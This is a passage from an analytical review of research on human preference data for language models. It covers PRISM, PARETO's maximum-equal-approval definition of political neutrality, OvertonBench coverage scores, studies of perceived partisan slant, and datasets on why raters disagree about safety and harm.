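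Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores (R-squared = 0.06). The analysis did not separate out differences in how generously people used the slider, so the remaining 94% includes those differences as well as the substance of the answers, the raters' opinions and noise.

### Stated preferences and ratings

Most survey participants thought it important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about the importance of value alignment, the fit between a model and people's values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Since the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants would have given it between 28 and 80. A developer who used participants' ratings to match a model to people's values would therefore be pursuing a goal that many participants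 did not consider especially important, though some who scored it near the middle may have had no view.

Kirk and colleagues asked about the same qualities in the survey and after each conversation, so they could compare what people said they wanted with what they said about the answer they chose. For every quality except safety, participants who thought the chosen answer did well on it also tended to say it had influenced their choice. But both judgements were at most weakly correlated with their survey responses.

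One explanation, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue for, is that people form their preferences as they rate. But a participant may also value creativity in general and then ask about tax law, where it is irrelevant. Participants also judged these qualities only for their favourite answer, and most of those judgements were close to 100, which leaves little variation for the survey to predict. Kirk and colleagues mention the conversation, the model and the task design as possible causes. Still, the weak correlation is a good reason not to substitute a questionnaire about AI models for ratings of actual answers.

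### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who lets a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew a group at random from the US sample, picked the model with the highest average score in that group, and looked at how the wider sample had rated it. They did this many times with mixed groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 that were only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They also ran the experiment on the British sample.

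Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample rated poorly. In the US sample, all-male groups also did worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. "Worse" has a strict meaning here, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Let F(t) be the probability that the chosen model's average rating in the population is t or lower. Mixed groups dominate all-male groups if

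F_mixed(t) ≤ F_men(t) for every t.

For any minimum rating, a mixed group is at least as likely as an all-male one to choose a model rated above it. This comparison doesn't measure the size of the difference, which could be small.

All-white groups appeared to choose slightly better models for the US population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse ones for non-white people. This is probably because white people made up most of the sample, so their preferences dominated the average, and all-white groups estimated those preferences more precisely. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that leaving out non-white raters was an improvement.

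The experiment does not show why the groups preferred different models. Men and women may have wanted different things from an answer, or they may have asked about different subjects, since they wrote their own prompts. The ratings also covered all three types of conversation, so the harm from an unrepresentative group could be larger or smaller for abortion or immigration alone.

When participants in the US sample saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they gave it the top score 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if all four were equally good. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone in a population. That seems right, although the 45% exaggerates the disagreement if some people would have scored the same answers differently on another day. Researchers have since examined this possibility using repeated ratings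 in PRISM.

### Limits of free conversation

Participants wrote their own prompts, which made the task closer to ordinary chatbot use but meant that people rarely rated the same answers. Different people did sometimes ask nearly the same thing. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when the context was the same, but groups this small can't establish whether religion was the reason. Panels in which many people rate the same political answers are better suited to that question.

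For contested questions, the bigger problem is that nobody asked participants for their views on the issue, so analysts can't separate agreement with an answer from a judgement of its quality. The survey did not ask about political affiliation either. Analysts can use religion or the written self-descriptions as clues, but these are poor substitutes for asking participants directly about an issue such as abortion.

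Participants may also have given high scores for reasons unrelated to quality or agreement. They continued the conversation with the top-scored model, so a bored participant might have picked an offensive one because it was more fun to argue with. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

The answers were also unusually short. The researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, to keep length from influencing the ratings and to spare the participants effort. Most models exceeded the limit, and answers averaged 89 words. That leaves little room to explain both sides of the abortion debate, so balanced answers may have been rated lower than they would have been at full length. The models date from 2023, so PRISM's rankings are only of historical interest, but its evidence that rankings depend on who rates and what they ask about is more likely to remain valid.

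### The range of answers on offer

Raters can only judge the answers they see. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. One rater would like an answer that draws on her faith, while another would prefer a secular one. If all the answers are secular, the religious rater can give them low scores on PRISM's slider, but researchers can't tell from those scores that she wanted a religious answer.

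*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, from a team mostly at Meta, tests whether models offer as much variety as people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity hacks or a funny wedding toast, and chose their favourite of four answers to each. These 15,000 people are separate from the 3,603 who produced the Community Alignment dataset.

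To vary the answers, the researchers had a Llama model write them from different perspectives and selected three by hand, one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth answer was the model's default response. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, tolerance and taking part in decisions.

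A choice scored 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each scale. Most averages were near the middle, but in every country substantial numbers of people leaned towards each combination of values. The countries looked similar, so knowing that a user is Brazilian would help little in predicting which answers she prefers.

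The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models (a different set from PRISM's 21) and had GPT-4o classify their answers. In English, the answers were almost all on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people had averages within the models' range on both scales. On at least one scale, the rest leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

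The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis excludes every case in which a person chose the default response, which ranged from 35% of choices in India to 61% in the United States. If all four answers had been equally attractive, the figure would have been 25%. Including these choices moves people's averages towards self-expression, where the models are, although many people in every country still lean towards survival values. People may also have chosen the default because it was a better answer, rather than because of the values it expressed. The prompts were mostly non-political, so the size of the gap on contested questions is unknown.

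Even so, the narrow range of answers limits what raters can express. Developers usually generate several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. When the researchers drew four answers this way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. When they instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

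The team also tested whether the range of answers affects what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always prefers, for example, the more traditional answer. They trained a small Llama model on these choices, then checked how often its answers expressed the preferred value more strongly than the original model's. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

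| Value the simulated rater preferred | Answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

These figures are for one training method, direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. Using answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. The simulated raters were far more single-minded than real people, and GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the test does not show how well a model would learn from human ratings. But it suggests that PRISM's participants had limited opportunity to express any differences in their values. Their ratings may therefore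 understate how much people disagree about what a model should say.

Raters for the Community Alignment dataset saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer at the start of each conversation. They made 233,319 comparisons in 2025, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English, and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median rater held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The team removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. Some checks offered one relevant answer among three absurd ones, such as a recipe in reply to a request for a school essay.

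At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much raters disagree about the same answers. The team also recorded raters' political orientation. However, the shared prompts are less useful for studying contested questions, because the team excluded politics, human rights and hate speech when generating them. Raters could bring up abortion or immigration in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged those answers.

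## Large panels rating the same political answers

Unlike PRISM and Community Alignment, ratings collected by three other research teams can show how people on opposite sides of a political issue judge the same answer. Each team showed a large panel of Americans a fixed set of answers to political questions. One team asked which side an answer favoured, another whether people approved of it, and the third whether people saw their own view represented in it.

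### Which side an answer favours

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them, and judged their partisan slant. They made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each. These assessments measure perceived slant, the political side that raters think an answer favours.

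*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article for Stanford's business school, also reports that people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was larger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived left lean, four times that of Google's, and those of Elon Musk's xAI had the second largest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems hard to reconcile with the counts by party, but independents may have pulled the averages toward neutral, or the figures may come from different calculations.

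The most informative part of this result is that Democrats also saw a left lean, since they had no obvious reason to say that answers they liked were slanted their way. If only Republicans had seen it, they might have been calling answers biased because they disliked them. The size of the measured lean still depends on who is in the panel, and a panel with more Republicans would have reported a larger one.

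The team later repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that raters found all of them except Google's Gemini noticeably left-leaning, with xAI's Grok furthest to the left. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models.

One of the original questions was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, saying that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning and an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Gemini gave strong arguments on both sides and noted the lack of consensus, and people rated its answer as neutral.

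The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Participants found the resulting answers less slanted and better, and were more willing to trust and use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. This is fairly good evidence that a simple instruction changes how people see an answer, but it's less clear what in the answers they were reacting to. Harrison reports that the neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Readers may take these as a sign of even-handedness even when the arguments favor one side.

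Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality marks to answers they judged unslanted than to slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. He takes this as evidence that Americans don't want a model that echoes their politics. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the neutrality instruction, because raters judged both quality and slant. A Democrat who agrees with an answer may see it as good sense and call it both unslanted and excellent. A better test would set each answer's political slant before raters see it.

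Hall also warns that people may think an accurate answer is slanted, or an inaccurate one neutral. The team reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by choosing questions that depend mainly on values. For example, a reader who believes that executions deter murder could see an accurate summary of deterrence research as left-leaning. Hall and his colleagues planned to test questions on which the facts are clear, partly to find out whether people see a matter-of-fact tone as biased.

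### Approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to slant as a criterion because a model can avoid it by refusing to answer. If a model answers "Should abortion be legal?" with "I can't discuss that", few people would be satisfied, even though few would think it favoured a party. The researchers instead define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They tested this idea on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants and released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

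For each issue, the researchers chose a standard opinion-survey question that splits people into two sides. On abortion, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most cases. They then collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") to loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?").

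Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were default responses, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The models were told only to use about 150 words and light formatting, with no instruction about taking or avoiding a side. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced response. To make the balanced response, it condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added a short opening and a closing that took no side. The "for" paragraph came first for half the prompts on each issue.

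Each participant got four of the 20 issues. For each issue, they gave their own position, read one randomly chosen answer, and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". They didn't know which model had written the answer or how the researchers had prompted it. The dataset's 208,152 evaluations come from 29,736 readings, because participants gave seven ratings each time they read an answer.

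To calculate an approval score, the researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "disagree" to 0.25, and so on up to 1 for "strongly agree", and averaged the results for each side. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", and closer to "agree". It is not the percentage of people who approved.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores for answer y to prompt x. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

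y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Without the frontier, the definition would favor answers that both sides dislike equally. A refusal that scored 0.30 with both sides would have no gap, so it would rank above an answer that scored 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other, even though both sides rated that answer higher.

In theory, there is one point on the frontier where the two scores are equal. Stray and colleagues reason that small changes to a text can shift approval by small amounts, so the frontier should be roughly continuous. If some answers on it please one side more and others please the other more, it must cross the line of equal approval somewhere. It can't cross twice, because the higher point would be better for both sides, so the lower one would not be on the frontier. In practice, the researchers could only pick the best of the eight kinds of answer they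 tested on each issue.

The table shows average approval scores over the 20 issues and how often each kind of answer was the maximum equal approval answer.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues with maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
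| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's default and the balanced response both have an average gap of 0.01, but the balanced response scores higher with both sides, so Grok's default is not on the frontier for these averages. Grok's default also has larger gaps on individual issues, which offset each other in the average. The liberal side rated it higher on abortion and universal basic income, and the conservative side rated it higher on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

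The other four defaults did better with liberals on average, which matches the direction of the lean Westwood's participants perceived. But on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the defaults did better with the conservative side.

Results for single issues are much less certain than the averages. On each issue, about 93 people per side read each kind of answer. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible for this scale, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.06. Several of the answers are closer together than that, so repeating the study could well change the winner on some issues. The exact formula for picking a winner made little difference, as the balanced response won on 60% of issues whether the researchers minimised the difference between the two scores, minimised their ratio, or picked the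 answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side.

A model's apparent default also depends on the test. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post investigation put political questions to six leading models and found that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied, in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, that the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words, and that ChatGPT usually gives both sides under realistic conditions. That is one person's test, but 30 words do leave little room for a second side. PARETO's 150-word limit is less severe, though still shorter than many chatbot answers.

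### What balance costs

People rated answers arguing their own side about 0.75 and answers arguing the other side just under 0.50. Each side rated the balanced response 0.06 lower than an answer arguing its own side. Stray and colleagues describe the average drop as under 10% and suggest that balanced models could appeal even to partisans.

Balance lowered ratings by 0.06, a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. Answers that argued for a rater's side scored only about one step higher than answers that argued against it, so the loss was more than a fifth of that difference. On average, raters neither approved nor disapproved of arguments against their own position, which could reflect general indifference or strong reactions in both directions.

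A developer would probably compare the balanced response with the model's current default. For GPT, the balanced response raised the conservative score from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered the liberal score from 0.72 to 0.69, which is a clear improvement if both sides count equally.

The study does not show which answer people would choose if they saw several, because each participant read only one per issue. A balanced answer that seems fine alone might look evasive beside one that says what the reader already believes. It could then lose a head-to-head vote if the larger group of raters preferred the other answer, even if the smaller group strongly preferred the balanced one.

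The loss of approval was also much larger on some issues. On abortion, the balanced response lost 26% of conservative approval compared with the conservative answer. On moving money from police departments to social services, it lost 14% of liberal approval. Because each side had a paragraph of equal length, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. That is probably part of the explanation. One participant wrote about a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." But the arguments can still differ in strength, and GPT may have left out more of what conservatives valued when it condensed the case against abortion.

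The written feedback gives some idea of how common this objection is. The researchers looked at cases in which a participant's seven ratings averaged 0.25 or lower, which happened for 4% of balanced responses, 7% of defaults and 14% of one-sided answers. A language model then sorted the comments by type of complaint. It classified 10% of the comments on disliked balanced responses as complaints about false balance, compared with 6% for defaults. So only about 0.4% of readings of balanced responses combined strong dislike with this complaint. The analysis leaves out people who disliked an answer less strongly, who may have had the same objection.

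The same model classified 45% of the comments on balanced answers that people disliked as complaints that the answer was one-sided. The figure is rough, because the model saw the comments without the answers and the category was broad. But it fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Stray and colleagues expected this effect, which means no answer is likely to look neutral to everyone.

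In PARETO, answers to politically or emotionally charged prompts received significantly less approval than answers to neutral ones. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall deliberately began with questions that didn't lead the model, so they may have given models an easier task than users do. However, PARETO's participants were reading answers to other people's questions. One prompt asks whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour who slammed his door while speaking Spanish. A reader offended by the question may mark down any answer that takes it seriously, while the person who asked might be satisfied. PARETO can't separate these reactions from a real drop in answer quality.

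### Five criteria, similar ratings

Besides approval, participants rated whether the answer was fair, whether it was biased against their view, whether it included their view, and whether it summarised the issue well. After the researchers reversed the bias rating, the five ratings correlated moderately to strongly. They also led to much the same conclusions about the models, although earlier evidence suggested that the wording of a criterion can matter a great deal. Stray and colleagues argue that all five measure a single underlying attitude. They cite research on news credibility, in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also tend to correlate.

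The layout of the task may have strengthened the correlations. Participants saw the five statements together on one screen, in random order, with the same five buttons for each. A participant with a general impression of the answer could easily have applied it to every statement. Asking different people about each statement would show how much of the correlation comes from the layout.

On average, participants' fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for the balanced response than for an answer on their own side. A liberal who had read only the liberal case thought it was about as fair as an answer that gave both cases. Members of a panel that leans heavily one way could therefore sincerely rate a one-sided answer as fair, and a developer would discover the problem only by looking at ratings from the other side. The same tendency may explain the high marks Hall found for unslanted answers,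 some of which may have agreed with the rater.

Approval also correlated with trust in the model and with willingness to use it again. Stray and colleagues see this as a sign that a neutral model could succeed commercially. That is encouraging, but people who say in a short paid survey that they would use a model may not choose it over a competitor.

### Whether people find their own view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, start from the idea that an answer to a contested question should represent every reasonable viewpoint. The set of reasonable viewpoints is often called the Overton window. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, measures how much of that window an answer covers:

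coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / all viewpoints found on the question

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. For example, the researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that represented only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. Since about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and 5% held the mixed position, the same answer would have a weighted coverage of 0.66.

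The team recruited 1,208 Americans to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions, 15 from Westwood's study and 45 from PRISM. Each participant got three questions and, for each one, wrote a short statement of their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The rating question was "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

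An algorithm then grouped people who had voted similarly, and the researchers treated each group as holding one viewpoint. They counted a model as covering that viewpoint if its answer had an average rating of at least 4 within the group. With this method, researchers don't have to define the sides in advance, and the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it.

After adjustment for differences between questions, the models' OvertonScores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.687. The average weighted score was 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.524, the score a model would get by representing just the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree with each other about whether an answer represents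 them.

These scores are hard to interpret. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them belonged to about three people. If two of them gave an answer a 4, the third person's choice between 3 and 4 would decide whether the model covered that viewpoint. The threshold is also stricter than the formal definition, which requires only that most people in a group feel represented. If six people out of ten gave an answer a 4 and the other four gave it a 1, most would feel represented, but the average would be 2.8. The researchers did find that the rankings were stable when they changed the threshold.

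The rating question is also ambiguous. Suppose an answer gives one paragraph to each of six positions on guns. A reader who holds one of those positions might say that her view is fully represented because it has its own paragraph, or that it is barely represented because the other five paragraphs disagree with her. If many people read the question the second way, no single answer could score close to 1.0, and the low scores would partly reflect the task rather than the answers.

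The models' ranking depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions but last on the PRISM questions by the weighted score. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions by the unweighted score and first on the PRISM questions by the weighted score. A model's overall OvertonScore is therefore weak evidence of how well it represents opinion on specific issues such as abortion or immigration.

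Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with the perceived slant of seven models on the 15 questions the two studies shared. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted (r = −0.41, where a more negative slant score means a stronger lean towards Democrats). For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but was the second most slanted model in Westwood's ranking. The researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between covering more viewpoints and looking neutral, because a model can look neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out minority views. This is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

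Counting viewpoints also gives models an incentive to add more of them, even ones that nobody supports. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends combining coverage with a check that people hold the views in an answer or consider them defensible. The survey also notes that the result depends on who proposes the viewpoints and who judges them.

### Competing ideas of neutrality

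The three criteria can favour different answers to the same question. A refusal to discuss abortion shows no slant, but it represents nobody's view and probably gets little approval, since PRISM's participants tended to give refusals low scores. An answer that gives the cases for and against legal abortion could add a third position, such as allowing it only in the first twelve weeks. This raises coverage if people who hold that position feel represented, but it may lower approval among people who reject the position or find the longer answer tedious.

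Stray and colleagues see this as an advantage of their criterion, since an OvertonScore, as formally defined, always improves as a model adds perspectives. But people in the survey rated how well the whole answer represented them, so adding a view could also lower the ratings of people who were satisfied before.

Researchers also disagree about whether neutrality is the right goal. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite work arguing that true neutrality is impossible, and offer pluralism as an alternative. Stray and colleagues keep the term but define it by its purpose. They draw on mediation research to argue that a neutral party is useful because both sides of a conflict trust it, and that a source everyone trusts is better than separate sources for hostile groups. They also appeal to John Stuart Mill, who thought people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, and to John Rawls,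 who thought people should choose fair rules without knowing their own position in society.

One objection to treating two sides equally is that it can preserve an unfair status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, so equal weight gives them more influence than their numbers would. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. Their first point doesn't always hold, because a small group can be powerful, as wealthy opponents of higher taxes might be. Hall raises a similar concern about neutral answers and advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about.

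Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. PARETO has two per issue, while OvertonBench found six on gun control. For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest choosing k positions so that every like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population gets fair representation. With four positions, a group would need a quarter of the population to be guaranteed representation. The mixed view on guns, held by 5%, would need 20 positions, which is far too many for a short answer. The rule depends on how many people hold a view, regardless of how good the arguments for it are.

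Dividing people by party can also hide disagreement over a specific issue. Most of PARETO's participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had relatively little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. An answer about unions could therefore seem balanced between Democrats and Republicans while pleasing only one side of that dispute.

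Everyone on the three panels was in the United States. Researchers could apply maximum equal approval to any country where they can identify opposing groups, but nobody knows yet whether balanced answers would do as well elsewhere. The left lean is also relative to American opinion. An answer in favour of government health coverage might seem liberal to an American but ordinary to many Europeans.

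None of the studies checked whether the answers were accurate. Stray and colleagues expect maximum equal approval to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this for future research. Their expectation seems reasonable for errors that hurt one side and are recognisable to its members. Maximum equal approval wouldn't help with errors that neither side notices, such as a wrong figure for the number of workers on the minimum wage. Approval could also fall when a model states an established fact that one side dislikes.

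Hall gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall argues that a model should set out the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Developers would have to decide which kind of question they are dealing with, which Hall accepts is often very hard.

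## Why different raters disagree

Two raters who prefer different answers to a question about abortion may disagree about abortion itself. They may also want answers of different lengths, or one of them may have misread the question. To separate these causes, researchers collect several ratings of each item and look for patterns in which items and raters produce disagreement.

### Causes in the prompts and answers

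Zhang and colleagues began with the pairs of answers that split raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of general requests. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters stated how strong their preferences were. HelpSteer2's raters only scored the answers, so the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

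The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement after examining 100 pairs of answers that raters disagreed about in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. This is far more than chance would predict, but they still fairly often gave different explanations for the same disagreement.

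| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | The answers address different valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
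| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160 because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. In one underspecified prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a database, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either.

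Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not raters' mistakes. That is plausible, but this kind of coding can't establish it, because the coders inferred the causes after the fact and almost any two answers differ in length or format. Even if a rater had clicked at random, the coders could have attributed the disagreement to length. Also coding pairs on which all the raters agreed would help. If those answers differed in length just as often, length would be a weak explanation.

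The taxonomy has no category for raters who disagree about a contested issue, and the closest causes it lists fall under refusals. One MultiPref prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea and the other listed methods, so a rater's choice could easily depend on her views about animals. Another prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other said they are not privileged. Raters who disagreed about these answers may have had different political views, or some may have disliked the tone of one answer.

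In MultiPref, the three causes most likely to involve values (safety, complying versus refusing, and different kinds of refusal) add up to 41% of disagreements. This probably overstates disagreement about values, since the causes can overlap and some of these disagreements concerned tone. In HelpSteer2, the same three causes account for only 4%. Most disagreement about general requests therefore seems to have little to do with values, but the gap between the datasets shows how much this depends on the prompts. The share could be much higher among answers about abortion or immigration.

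### DICES and the safety of chatbot answers

To study how raters differ, researchers need many raters for each item and some information about each rater. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The larger of its two sets has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. The smaller set has 350 conversations, of which about 22% concerned race and 14% politics, and every rater judged all of them.

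For the smaller set, the team recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by race and age. The raters judged the chatbot's last answer in each conversation. The team removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated slightly over 60% of the answers safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%.

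The researchers derived these verdicts from each rater's responses to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. They counted an answer as unsafe if the rater said "yes" to any of the questions. This rule can turn occasional mistakes into frequent disagreements. If a rater wrongly clicked "yes" on 2% of questions, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would count 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% of safe answers as unsafe. One question also asked whether the chatbot had engaged in or downplayed a controversial topic. A rater who took this literally could mark a careful, balanced answer about abortion as unsafe, while someone who read it more loosely would not.

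A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations. The expert's label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Experts may have noticed risks that most people miss, or they may have applied a stricter company standard.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial groups. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most by measures of how concentrated a group's votes were on one verdict. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from noise caused by rater error, poor task design or low-quality items.

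*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) analysed both DICES sets together, with 252 raters. It found that race, gender and age often mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them, so that result needs repeating. The survey of raters' backgrounds covered race, gender, age, education and sexual orientation but not political views, which makes DICES less useful for studying political answers.

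In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects the history of racist violence against Black Americans. If so, a majority vote among mostly white raters would have hidden a serious problem with the answer.

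### PluriHarms and the harm of prompts

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected more detailed information about raters, including their politics and moral values. Its raters were 100 Americans recruited through Prolific who passed all the attention checks. Each rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, for a total of 15,000 ratings. The scale's example of a 0 was asking about the weather in Seattle, and its example of a 100 was asking for help with trafficking children.

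The raters judged prompts, with instructions to imagine that an AI assistant had responded helpfully and accurately. Their ratings are therefore closer to a judgement about which requests a model should fulfil than about how it should answer them, which makes the dataset more relevant to refusals than to political slant. Li and colleagues chose prompts because prompts don't depend on a particular model and people can rate more of them in a session.

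To create the prompts, a language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 risky requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts, favouring the middle of the range. People's average ratings correlated fairly well with the intended harm levels (0.59), and raters disagreed more about prompts with medium to high intended harm. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects appear most often in academic literature on self-harm, which could plausibly come from a student, a nurse or someone in danger.

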